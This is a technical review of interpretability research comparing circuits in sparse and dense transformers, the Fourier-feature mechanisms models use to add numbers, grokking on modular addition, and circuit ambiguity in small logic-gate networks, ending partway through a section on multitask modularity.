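Gao and colleagues trained transformers similar to GPT-2 on Python code that larger OpenAI models had generated. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, until only about 1 in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. A neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few *residual channels* (single coordinates of the residual stream), which discourages the spreading of a concept over many channels. They also limited activations mildly, allowing about one in four to be nonzero.

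For the test, they wrote 20 tasks that each offer a choice between two next tokens. In one, the model has to choose whether `.add` or `+=` follows a variable, depending on whether an earlier line made it a set or a string. Their pruning method learns which nodes to keep and replaces every other node's activation with its average over the pretraining data. It looks for the smallest circuit that reaches a loss of 0.15 on the task, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

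The nodes in these circuits are much smaller units than attention heads, so node and edge counts can't be compared with the 26 heads in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit. Each node is a neuron, a channel inside a head, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to a residual channel. An edge is one nonzero weight between two nodes, so a neuron that reads one channel and writes to one makes a circuit of three nodes and two edges.

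Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with a dense one that had about the same pretraining loss. On average across the tasks, the sparse model's circuits had roughly one-sixteenth as many edges as the dense model's, and the gap was similar at every target loss they tried. Ablating the circuits' nodes while leaving the rest of the network intact severely damaged performance on the tasks.

Part of the gap probably arises because the method prunes nodes rather than individual edges. Every nonzero weight between two surviving nodes counts as an edge, whether or not it matters. If ten neurons read from ten channels, a dense model has 100 edges, while a sparse model in which each neuron reads one channel has ten. Both circuits have the same number of nodes, but 90 of the dense circuit's edges may do nothing for the task.

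Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, ran a replication on models trained on simple English stories and counted nodes instead. Sparse models still had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, matching a pronoun to a name and a simplified version of IOI. On the third, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one, and the reduction was smaller. So the effect also appears when counting nodes, but it is less uniform than the 16-fold average suggests.

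The models also differ in width. Making a model sparser at a fixed total size raises its pretraining loss, so a sparse model that matches a dense one is presumably larger, with more dimensions in which to keep features apart. Korznikov and colleagues controlled for width, although they limited activations instead of weights and measured how interpretable the neurons are, not circuit size. They had a language model describe each neuron and then use the description to predict where else the neuron was active. The predictions were right 86.6% of the time for the sparse model, 60.5% for a dense model of equal loss and 66.7% for a dense model of equal width, where guessing would score 50%. In that experiment, sparsity improved the predictions much more than the small gain from width.

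### Closing a string

A Python string must close with the same type of quote that opened it, single or double. The sparse circuit for choosing the closing quote has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

Two neurons in the first MLP layer respond to the opening quote. The first is positive for either kind of quote, so it marks where the string began. The second is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. Several layers later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second's as its value. The head's query at the end of the string is always the same, so it attends to the opening quote and copies the second neuron's sign from there. A positive sign raises the score of the double closing quote, and a negative sign raises the score of the single one.

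Even in a weight-sparse transformer, a small circuit can still be entangled. The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses only 9 of them. When Gao and colleagues checked the nodes against all the pretraining data, some kept a single meaning and others did not.

### Counting brackets, and a failure the circuit predicts

Deciding whether a list should close with one bracket or two is harder, because the model has to know whether the list sits inside another list. The token for an opening bracket writes to three residual channels. A head in layer 2 combines them into a signal that is active at every opening bracket. This head pays nearly equal attention to every position, so what it writes to the residual stream is an average:

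$$\text{depth signal} \approx \frac{\text{opening brackets so far}}{\text{tokens so far}}$$

A head in layer 4 turns the depth signal into a yes-or-no answer. The head has an *attention sink*, which receives its attention by default. It attends to the text only if the depth signal is strong enough to compete with the sink, and then it raises the score of the double bracket.

Averaging is a poor way to count brackets because the average falls as the list gets longer. In a made-up example with a threshold of 0.15, a nested list with two opening brackets gives a signal of 0.2 after ten tokens and a flat list gives 0.1, so the model closes both correctly. If the nested list runs on to 40 tokens, its signal falls to 0.05, and the model will probably make the mistake of closing it with one bracket. An unmatched opening bracket in a comment before a flat list should cause the opposite mistake, making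 the model close the list with two brackets.

Gao and colleagues found both failures. The failure on long lists occurs in the full, unpruned model and closely tracks the strength of the depth signal. This is better evidence for the circuit than its low loss, because the prediction was about inputs that weren't used to find the circuit.

Dense models of similar capability also fail on long lists. This suggests that they also count by averaging, although other methods could fail on long lists too. A second experiment also suggests that sparse and dense models follow the same rules. Gao and colleagues trained sparse models alongside a dense one, with learned maps ("bridges") that translate between their activations at each layer. They changed a sparse model's signal for the type of quote from double to single and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model then became much more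 likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar test on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. If the two kinds of model follow the same rules, dense training makes circuits larger and more spread out without making the algorithm more complicated.

These examples are tidier than most, because Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple and spent about a day on each, removing leftover nodes by hand. Their account of bracket counting omits 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, which have 1,217 edges between them. They describe the third circuit, for the set-or-string task, only in outline. It copies the variable's name onto the token that follows its assignment and later uses the name to find that token again, much as the induction heads in GPT-2 small do.

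### Breadth held constant

The sparse and dense models trained on the same varied Python code, yet their circuits differ roughly 16-fold in number of edges. The breadth of the training data alone therefore cannot determine the size of a circuit.

That does not rule out an effect of breadth within dense models, because Gao and colleagues trained no model on a single task. Their results fit two explanations. Breadth and density might work together, with broad data supplying the features and a dense network storing them in overlapping form. Narrowing the data would then shrink dense circuits a great deal but sparse circuits hardly at all. Alternatively, spare capacity alone may explain large dense circuits, as it may explain the 26 heads in GPT-2 small. In that case, a dense network trained only to close strings would also have a large circuit.

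Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, varied both the training tasks and the sparsity. Their models predict the next step of a proof in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Four of the nine tasks need a single rule of logic and five combine several. The models were first trained on single-rule proofs, combined proofs or both, at five levels of sparsity from fully dense to 90% zeros. All were then trained with reinforcement learning on combined proofs, so none of the final models is a pure single-task network.

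Sheng and Fu's main finding is that comparisons of this kind can overstate how much two models' circuits overlap. A dense model and one with 75% of its weights at zero seemed to share a circuit when judged by their ten highest-scoring attention heads, but breaking ties between equally scored heads at random sharply reduced the overlap. When Sheng and Fu compared groups of connections, the overlap was low, sometimes close to chance. They also found that training on more varied formats lowered accuracy on the tasks, so a researcher who broadens the training data may end up comparing the circuits of a better model with those of a worse one.

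### Small circuits that the full model does not use

Drori replicated the smaller circuits but doubts that they are faithful. The pruning method searches thousands of nodes for a set that gives the right answers, and it can find one that produces them through a mechanism the full model doesn't use.

One test used a nonsense task in which the right next word was "is" after a clause about a man and "when" after a clause about a woman. The model had no reason to learn this rule, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it with over 95% accuracy. The real pronoun task needed about ten nodes for a similar loss, so the method does distinguish the two tasks, but not by a wide margin.

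In the simplified IOI task, the pronoun at the end has to match the gender of the first of two names. Drori pruned on prompts in which the names always had opposite genders, so choosing the opposite of the second name's gender worked as well as the real rule. Of 100 pruning runs with different random starts, 77 reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits failed almost completely when both names had the same gender, whereas the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% on those prompts. These circuits therefore used a rule that the model did not use, or at least did not use alone.

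Normalisation may make the counts too low. Transformers rescale the residual stream before each layer reads it. Pruning removes most of what the layers write, so the stream shrinks and the rescaling amplifies what is left. A few nodes can then do a job that the full model spreads across many. When Drori fixed the scale at its value in the full model, the circuits became much larger.

Most of these tests replaced ablated nodes with zero, while Gao and colleagues used averages. Drori thinks averages might have given more faithful circuits, though the circuit for matching a pronoun to a name would have needed about 100 more nodes. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that their circuits would not fully pass a stricter test, in which each irrelevant node takes values drawn from other inputs instead of its average. The same pruning method produced the dense circuits, so some of the errors may cancel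 in the 16-fold ratio, but nobody has checked. Drori suggests repeating the comparison with a more faithful method. Until someone does, the ratio is known only for circuits found with this method.

### One weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) used a different test, without pruning, in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*. They removed single weights from MLP layers and recorded where in a body of text the predictions changed most. A language model then wrote short Python functions to describe those places, such as "the current token is `import` or `from`".

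To score a description, they removed the weight everywhere and restored it only where the description applied. If removing the weight raises the loss by 0.0010 and restoring it in the described places brings the loss to within 0.0001 of normal, the description recovers 90% of the effect. They also tried restoring the weight everywhere except the described places, which should recover little. A description passes if restoring the weight in the described places recovers at least 75% of the effect, restoring it everywhere else recovers at most 25%, and the description applies to at most half of the text. To count as reliable, it must also pass on average across ten new samples of text.

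| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable description |
|---|---|
| Sparse code model of Gao and colleagues | 15% |
| Sparse story model of Drori | 9.6% |
| Dense story model of Drori | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense, trained on broad text) | 0.4% |

The gap is wider among the weights whose removal has the largest effect. Up to 20–30% of those in the sparse models have a description that works on new text, compared with 0–3% in the dense models. But dense models have very few such weights, and the sample from Pythia-70m contained none, so the figure for dense models is based on little data. The comparison between the two story models is the fairest because they share an architecture and a training corpus.

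The test provides more evidence about entanglement than about size. If a weight matters only in one describable kind of context across the whole range of the training text, it does not have many unrelated functions. Failing the test is harder to interpret. The descriptions cover only nearby tokens, so a weight that tracks whether a passage is about a person would fail even if it did nothing else. A weight in a dense network may also fail because its effect is too small to measure reliably. Spreading the work over many weights would make each weight's effect small, whether or not each weight has several functions.

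Ordinary models may also be less tangled than this suggests. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that plain MLP neurons describe circuits about as sparsely as the features from sparse autoencoders do. Sparse autoencoders are auxiliary networks that split a model's activations into a larger set of rarely active features. If overlap between features spread every task across most of the neurons, the neuron circuits would probably be less sparse than the feature circuits.

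### The cost of sparsity

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same capability, for both training and use. Much of this difference comes from hardware, because graphics processors are fast at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't form blocks. On the chips they consider, the units that multiply blocks perform about 989 trillion operations a second, while the general-purpose units perform about 60 trillion.

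With the total number of parameters fixed, setting more weights to zero makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Wider models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues could not keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters, and they do not expect models of this kind to match the most capable dense ones. Limiting activations seems to require less added width. According to a curve that Korznikov and colleagues fitted to 35 small models, cutting active neurons from 64 to 8 without raising the loss requires MLP layers only about 2.3 times as wide.

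When Gao and colleagues trained on more tokens, the pretraining loss improved but the pruned circuits generally grew. The additional text was more of the same Python, so circuits can grow with the amount of training even when the range of tasks doesn't change. This complicates any comparison between a language model trained on billions of tokens and a small network trained briefly on one task.

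## Adding numbers: pretrained models and models trained only on addition

*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) compares two versions of GPT-2-XL, one pretrained on broad text and one trained only on addition. None of the comparisons so far used the same architecture for both kinds of training. GPT-2-XL is a larger relative of GPT-2 small, with 48 layers and about 1.5 billion parameters. The pretrained version was more accurate and used a more elaborate method.

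### One architecture, two starting points

Each problem asks for the sum of two numbers between 0 and 260, in one of five wordings such as "Put together 15 and 93". No sum exceeds 520, the largest number that GPT-2-XL's tokenizer represents as a single token, so the network gives its whole answer in one prediction.

One copy of the network started from the pretrained weights and trained on 27,400 of these problems for 50 epochs (passes over the data). It got 9 of the 3,420 test problems wrong, for an accuracy of 99.74%. A second copy started from random weights and trained on the same problems for 500 epochs, with an initial learning rate ten times higher. It got roughly 190 wrong, for an accuracy of 94.44%.

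### How the pretrained network adds 15 and 93

Zhou and colleagues tracked the model's prediction across layers with the logit lens, which applies the network's final readout to the residual stream after each layer. Between layers 20 and 30, the leading prediction is usually wrong but often within 10 of the right answer. Later layers correct it.

They then applied the readout to each layer's own contribution, which gives a score for every number from 0 to 520. Some contributions raise the scores of all numbers near the right answer. Others raise the scores of all numbers that leave the same remainder as the answer when divided by a particular number. For 15 + 93, the MLP in layer 33 raises the scores of even numbers, and the attention heads in layer 40 raise the scores of numbers that leave the same remainder as 108 when divided by 5 or 10.

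Fourier analysis describes such patterns as sums of waves. A wave with a period of 2 peaks at every second number, and one with a period of 520 rises and falls once over the whole range. The pretrained network's scores consist mostly of long waves, which track a number's size, and a few strong short waves with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. *Fourier features* are the parts of the network's internal state that represent numbers with a small set of such waves.

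The remainders for 15 + 93 are easy to check by hand. Both numbers are odd, so the sum is even. They leave remainders of 0 and 3 when divided by 5, so the sum leaves 3. Their last digits are 5 and 3, so the sum ends in 8. It could still be 98, 108, 118 or any other number ending in 8, and a rough size estimate is enough to choose among them. In the made-up scores below, the three short waves peak at 108, but the size estimate is slightly off, peaking at 105 and falling by 0.1 for each step away.

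| Candidate | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Size | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.7 | 2.3 |
| 105 | −1 | −0.81 | −0.31 | 0 | −2.12 |
| 107 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | −0.2 | −0.08 |
| 108 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.3 | 2.7 |
| 109 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | −0.4 | −0.28 |
| 118 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1.3 | 1.7 |

The right answer, 108, scores highest even though the size estimate is 3 too low. If the estimate had peaked at 102, 98 would have scored highest, and the error would have been exactly 10. The period-10 wave is enough to determine the last digit, but it gives 107 and 109 almost as high a score as 108. The period-2 wave lowers their scores.

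Short waves are also easier to position correctly. To put a wave's peak on exactly the right number, the network must choose among 520 positions for a period-520 wave but only two for a period-2 wave. When Zhou and colleagues kept only the period-2 component, the network's answers still had the right parity (odd or even) 99.59% of the time. With only the period-520 component, its answers were wrong more than 96% of the time, though they clustered around the correct one.

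They also filtered out either the long or the short waves from the layers' outputs and measured accuracy on the test set:

| Waves removed | From attention only | From MLP layers only | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long (size) | 99.12% | 35.89% | 5.94% |
| Short (remainders) | 78.36% | 98.10% | 27.08% |

The mistakes fit the explanation. Without long waves in the MLP layers, the network gives answers that are off by 10, 50 or 100 but have the right last digit. Without short waves in the attention layers, its answers are off by less than 6. So the MLP layers mainly estimate the size of the answer, and the attention layers mainly work out the remainder. But these roles overlap. Removing the short waves from the MLP layers lowers accuracy by less than two points, but removing them from both kinds of layer lowers it far more than removing them from attention alone. The MLP layers evidently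 carry remainder information that matters mostly when attention doesn't supply it, much as the backup name movers in GPT-2 small matter mostly when the main ones are disabled.

The mechanism does not seem to come from the extra training on addition. Zhou and colleagues found the same short waves in GPT-J and Phi-2, two other pretrained models, after giving them just four worked examples in the prompt. Most of these models' wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 (93% for GPT-J and 73% for Phi-2). All the wrong answers recorded for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were also off by multiples of 10, but the researchers could not look inside those models.

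### More complex, more accurate, or both

The copy trained from scratch has no strong short waves, either in its layers or in its number embeddings (the vectors that represent the number tokens at the input). All its test answers are within 2 of the correct one, and the MLP in layer 40 alone determines the final prediction. Zhou and colleagues conclude that this model approximates the answer without computing remainders. If so, its approximation is very accurate, since it gets 94% of the problems exactly right.

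The pretrained network therefore uses a more complicated algorithm, in the sense that it combines two kinds of calculation while the other network uses one. It is less clear whether its circuit is also larger, because Zhou and colleagues did not search for circuits or count components. The logit lens shows only what a layer contributes directly to the answer, so the layers before layer 40 could be doing a lot of preparation that it doesn't detect.

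The difference in accuracy also makes it harder to compare the circuits' sizes. A search that required 99% accuracy would find a circuit in the pretrained network but none in the network trained only on addition. The short waves seem to make the pretrained network exact, so it would be odd to call them needless complexity. A fairer test would require 94% accuracy from both networks and measure how much of the pretrained mechanism could be removed. If a small part of it could match the accuracy of the other network's whole circuit, the rest would be needed only for the last few points of accuracy.

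Results for GPT-2 small suggest that number embeddings account for much of the difference. The model reached only 53.95% accuracy when trained from scratch on the same problems. When Zhou and colleagues gave it the pretrained token embeddings, froze them, and trained all its other weights from random starting values, it learned much faster and reached 100% with each of five random seeds. Pretraining had supplied a useful way of representing numbers, and training on addition alone was enough for the model to learn an exact method that used it.

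However, freezing the embeddings both adds structure and removes a large set of trainable weights that the network could have used to memorise the training problems. A control with the same frozen vectors shuffled among the numbers would have separated the two effects, and it would have been easy to run. Still, a gap of 46 points probably isn't due only to the loss of trainable weights.

### Addition on a clock

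A year earlier, Nanda, Chan and colleagues had shown in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) that a small transformer can learn Fourier features without pretraining. They trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, 100 + 50 is 37. The model trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it quickly memorised these but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 epochs, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation *grokking*.

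The trained network turns each number into an angle, adds the angles, and checks which answer fits. For a frequency $k$, the number $a$ becomes the sine and cosine of the angle $\theta_a = w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. The attention and MLP layers combine these values for the two inputs according to standard identities such as

$$\cos(\theta_a + \theta_b) = \cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b$$

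The output weights then give each possible answer $c$ a score of roughly

$$\text{score}(c) \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big)$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the strength of each frequency. Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer. Turning the angles through a full circle changes nothing, so the network gets the clock's wraparound for free.

This network uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. One would be enough in principle, but the right answer would score only slightly higher than some wrong ones. Those wrong answers differ from one frequency to another, so the other frequencies rule them out. At frequency 14, for example, an answer that is off by 8 has a cosine of 0.998, almost the same as the right answer. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer has a cosine of −0.99.

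When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies, accuracy fell to chance. Removing all the others slightly improved performance. So a network that trained on a single task, from random weights, learned to compute with waves, which is what Zhou and colleagues' network failed to do. The two experiments differ in many ways:

| | Zhou and colleagues, from scratch | Nanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
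| Task | Ordinary addition up to 520 | Addition modulo 113 |
| Layers | 48 | 1 |
| Share of problems used for training | 80% | 30% |
| Weight decay | Default setting | 1 |
| Passes over the data | 500 | 40,000 |
| Weight updates | About 856,000 | 40,000 |

The difference in task is an obvious possible explanation. In ordinary addition, the answers lie along a line, so a network can estimate the size of the answer and then improve the estimate. In addition modulo 113, 112 + 1 is 0, so an estimate of size is badly wrong wherever the numbers wrap around.

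Regularisation may matter too. *Weight decay* shrinks all the weights a little at every update, which penalises solutions that need large weights. Nanda and colleagues found that their networks did not grok without regularisation. They describe weight decay as removing the memorised answers once the general method has formed. Zhou and colleagues report only that they used default settings, which in common software libraries means a weight decay of 0.01 or less.

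Training length is harder to compare. Nanda and colleagues' network made 80 times as many passes over its data, but Zhou and colleagues' GPT-2-XL made over 20 times as many updates, because it processed 16 problems at a time instead of the whole training set at once. GPT-2-XL had also already generalised, though with a different method, since it got 94% of unseen sums right and was never off by more than 2. It is therefore doubtful that it just needed more training to grok.

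### The format of the numbers

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), largely the same group, offer a more specific explanation in *Convergent Evolution*. They trained transformers with about 300 million parameters from random weights on addition alone. Their tokenizer gives each number up to 999 one token and splits longer numbers into groups of three digits. In one set of runs, every number and sum fitted into a single token, while in the other, the numbers had up to nine digits and took up to three tokens.

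Fu and colleagues tested what the networks had learned about each number by training a linear classifier to predict remainders from the number embeddings. The classifier predicted the remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly in every run with the longer numbers, but no better than chance with single-token numbers.

Splitting a sum into tokens turns it into modular addition. In 123,456 + 789,700 = 913,156, for example, the network has to add 456 and 700 to get the last three digits, but the output token is 156 because the extra thousand carries into the next group. Each output token is therefore a sum modulo 1,000, plus any carry, so remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 are part of the problem. When the whole sum fits into one token, the output is just the ordinary sum.

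Zhou and colleagues' sums all fit into one token, so the number format, rather than the narrow training, may be why their from-scratch network learned no remainders. The two studies do not match perfectly, though. Fu and colleagues' single-token networks were erratic, whereas Zhou and colleagues' network was inexact but never far off. With the AdamW optimizer, one of Fu and colleagues' runs grokked and the other never generalised.

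Fu and colleagues also trained networks on the same six-digit addition problems, changing only the tokenizer. One tokenizer split numbers into groups of three digits, and the other kept most numbers as single tokens. Only the network with split numbers learned the remainders. This is good evidence that the format matters, but token frequency may also have contributed. A tokenizer with a separate token for almost every six-digit number needs around a million tokens, so each one appears far less often in training.

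The number base also mattered. Networks trained on base-15 addition learned remainders for 3, 5 and 15, but those trained in base 16 learned none. Fu and colleagues point out that 10 and 15 split into coprime factors (2 and 5, 3 and 5), whereas 16 is a power of 2. Wraparound cannot fully explain these results, because it would lead one to expect networks to learn at least odd and even in base 16, where 2 divides every power of the base.

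If the addition runs used the weight decay of 0.01 that Fu and colleagues list for their language models, strong regularisation isn't necessary for these features either. Regardless, a network can learn the remainders from addition alone when the problem format requires them. Zhou and colleagues' comparison shows that pretraining helped with their particular problems, but it doesn't show that narrow training generally fails to learn the more exact method.

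### What broad text adds

Broad text has no output tokens that force a network to work with remainders, except in the occasional sum. Fu and colleagues tried to find out what in the text teaches them. They trained the same architecture on 10 billion tokens of educational web pages, disrupting the numbers in a different way each time. They report classifier accuracy as Cohen's κ, a scale on which 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. For the remainder after division by 10, which is simply the last digit, the results were as follows:

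| Change to training | κ for the last digit |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers in view of one another | 77.2 |
| No number in view of any other | 45.0 |
| Only two tokens of context | 40.6 |
| Numbers exchanged for those in other documents | 28.8 |
| Each number replaced with a random draw | About 0 |

The words around a number, other nearby numbers and a longer context all contribute to the score, and none of them accounts for all of it. This looks like positive transfer, in which learning one thing makes another easier, although the experiments varied the information in the text, not the number of tasks. The benefit also carried over to arithmetic. When Fu and colleagues trained two of these models further on addition, the one first trained on normal text learned faster than the one first trained on random numbers.

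The architecture and optimizer also had an influence. An LSTM trained on the normal text stayed at chance, and changing the optimizer lowered the transformer's score from 85.4 to 72.1. Two models trained on the same broad data can therefore represent numbers quite differently.

All the versions in the table still had strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10, even the one with random numbers. These waves are already present in how often each number occurs in text, so finding them in a model's embeddings is weak evidence that the model can use them. Fu and colleagues criticise earlier studies, including Zhou and colleagues', for relying on plots of these waves. The criticism applies less to the rest of that work. The embeddings of GPT-2 small pass the stricter test with a κ of 99.9 for the last digit, and the filtering experiments in GPT-2-XL show that removing the waves from its layers changes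 its answers. Fu and colleagues also cite Kantamneni and Tegmark's *Language models use trigonometry to do addition* (2025) as a second report that a pretrained model uses periodic features to add.

### One task, and a mechanism that keeps spreading

Schiffman (2026) found in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* that whether a network trained on only one task settles on a compact way of doing it depends on how long training continues. People comparing broad and narrow training tend to assume that it will.

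Schiffman's *algorithmic core* is a set of directions in a network's activations. The core is sufficient if the network can still do the task when only those directions remain, and necessary if removing them reduces performance to chance. Its size is measured in dimensions, so it cannot be compared with a count of heads or connections. Schiffman trained three two-layer transformers on addition modulo 53, with a weight decay of 1. All three had grokked by epoch 800. At epoch 900, Schiffman copied each network, switched off weight decay in the copy, and trained both versions to epoch 20,000.

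The cores grew from about 15 dimensions to about 50 with weight decay on, but stayed compact with it off. The number of dimensions sufficient for the task hardly changed, while the number that had to be removed to stop the network from doing the task grew. The networks kept the same algorithm but added more and more copies of it, and by the end they were using nearly all of the 26 frequencies available for a 53-hour clock, although one would be enough.

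It seems odd that a penalty on weights should produce redundancy. The reason is that weight decay penalises the sum of the squared weights, not the number of weights in use. Suppose the waves together must contribute a total of 1 to the right answer. A single wave of strength 1 costs $1^2 = 1$. Twenty-six waves of strength 1/26 contribute the same total and cost

$$26 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{26}\right)^2 = \tfrac{1}{26} \approx 0.04$$

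Schiffman's version allows for the fact that some waves separate the right answer from its neighbours better than others. If $\alpha$ lists the strengths of the waves, $\psi$ their usefulness and $\delta$ the margin the network needs, then training solves approximately

$$\min_{\alpha \ge 0} \lVert\alpha\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \alpha\cdot\psi \ge \delta$$

The solution gives each wave a strength proportional to its usefulness, so every wave is active. For a 53-hour clock, this is about ten times as efficient as relying on the single best wave. The argument depends on the waves occupying separate directions in the network. If they overlap, the advantage is smaller.

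Nanda and colleagues' network does not fit this theory well. It also trained with a weight decay of 1, for 40,000 updates, yet it relied on only five of 56 possible frequencies. Schiffman's networks trained only modestly longer, for about 60,000 updates. They also had a second layer, a smaller clock and dropout, any of which might matter. (Dropout alone does not cause the spreading, because it stayed on in the copies that remained compact.) Architecture certainly has an effect. According to the review of earlier work in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), one-layer networks made only of MLPs use all the available frequencies, about half the number of hours on the clock, while one-layer transformers use far fewer. Chance also has an effect. Schiffman's three networks settled on different frequencies, and *On the Mechanism and Dynamics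 of Modular Addition* (2026) explains how the features arise by a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which parts of a network win out because of favourable random starting weights.

In Schiffman's networks, the core more than tripled in size during training, even though the networks were trained on only one task. Comparing a pretrained model with one of these networks at epoch 900 could therefore lead to a different conclusion than comparing it with the same network at epoch 20,000.

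Schiffman also looked for cores in six pretrained models, from GPT-2 small to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. For choosing between singular and plural verbs, a single dimension was both sufficient and necessary in every model. That is compact for networks trained so broadly, but it describes where the result ends up in a late layer, not how many components computed it.

Indirect object identification needed more dimensions. Cores at two word positions, with 6 to 51 dimensions in total depending on the model, were enough to do the task, but disrupting it took 16 to 143. Schiffman suggests that this gap may come from the same kind of spreading as in modular addition. If so, weight decay and long training would cause some of the redundancy in pretrained circuits, and a network trained just as long on indirect object identification alone might have it too.

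## Small networks trained on one rule or several

In the comparisons so far, whenever the number of tasks changed, something else changed too, such as the size of the network or the variety of its inputs. Very small networks allow a more direct test because researchers can write the tasks themselves, add them one at a time, and sometimes check every possible circuit. But most studies of such networks either don't train a network on a single task or train one without looking for its circuit.

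### Several circuits for one function

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each on XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. They then ran every subset of its neurons and connections as a separate network, and 85 of these subsets, or circuits, computed XOR without error.

A made-up network with one hidden layer shows how this can happen. Four neurons read the inputs $a$ and $b$, each of which is 0 or 1:

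$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b),\quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1),\quad h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b),\quad h_4 = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a)$$

The network answers "true" when $h_1 - 2h_2 + h_3 + h_4$ is greater than 0.5.

| $a$, $b$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | $h_4$ | Total from $h_1$ and $h_2$ | Total from $h_3$ and $h_4$ | Total from all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
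| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two neurons compute XOR as "at least one, but not both", and the last two compute it as "$a$ without $b$, or $b$ without $a$". These circuits share no neurons and use different algorithms, but both compute XOR perfectly. They are also the same size, so we can't decide which is right by choosing the smaller one. In total, six of the 16 possible sets of neurons compute XOR perfectly.

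Even one circuit can have several interpretations. The neuron $h_1$ outputs 0, 1 or 2, so it computes OR if both 1 and 2 count as "on", and AND if only 2 does. With all four neurons in place, both readings are consistent with XOR, because $h_3$ and $h_4$ are enough to determine the answer. In the network that Méloux and colleagues trained, the 85 circuits had 45,543 such interpretations in total, an average of about 536 each. They also started with two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where each could be running. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, and there were 159 such places.

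Some of the ambiguity comes from a lenient test that checks only whether a circuit gives the right answers by itself. Wang and colleagues' completeness test is stricter because it also involves knocking out parts of the circuit. In the made-up network, only the set of all four neurons passes it, but the ambiguity about $h_1$ remains.

If an ordinary search finds a small circuit in a network trained on one rule and a large circuit in one trained on several, the difference may have nothing to do with the training.

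### From one logic gate to six

Méloux and colleagues next trained networks on one to six logic gates at once, with a separate output for each gate. Every network had three neurons in each hidden layer. The one-gate networks are a single-task control, since they have the same hidden layers and receive the same inputs as the others. The number of valid explanations fell significantly as the number of gates rose to four, and did not change significantly after that.

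This count of explanations could fall for opposite reasons. A network with more gates to compute may have less spare capacity, so each gate would need more of the neurons, fewer subsets would work on their own, and the smallest circuit would be larger. Alternatively, each gate may come to rely on a smaller part of the network, and a smaller circuit has fewer possible interpretations. Méloux and colleagues expected something like the second, but the count is consistent with both. They also skipped circuits containing 70% or more of the network's components because there were too many to test, so the count would miss any circuits that extra gates pushed past that limit. The same enumeration could give the size of the smallest perfect circuit for each number of gates, which would be a more direct measure of complexity.

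Width had a far larger effect. In networks trained on single gates, widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. A pretrained language model has both more tasks and more spare capacity than a small single-task network. In these experiments, adding tasks reduced the number of interpretations, while adding capacity increased it.

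### Five rules and a penalty on weights

*Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks* (Shi, Ouyang and Qian, 2026) kept the number of tasks fixed and varied how strongly training discouraged the use of many weights. The network takes two seven-bit binary numbers and computes $a+b$, $ab$, $a^2$, $b^2$ and $a(a+b)$, keeping the last seven bits of each answer. It has three hidden layers of 300 neurons and about 195,000 weights.

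To find out what each weight does, they set it to zero and recorded how much the output for each rule changed. For each rule, they marked the most important quarter of the weights in every matrix. Their modularity score then measures whether a marked weight matters to one rule or to several. If $p_r$ is the share of a weight's importance that belongs to rule $r$, the weight scores

$$z = \frac{\sum_r p_r^2 - 1/5}{1 - 1/5}$$

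and the score for a layer is an average in which more important weights count for more. A few cases show what the numbers mean:

| How the weight's importance divides among the rules | Score |
|---|---|
| All on one rule | 1 |
| 95% on one rule, 5% on another | 0.88 |
| Equally between two rules | 0.38 |
| Equally among three rules | 0.17 |
| Equally among all five | 0 |

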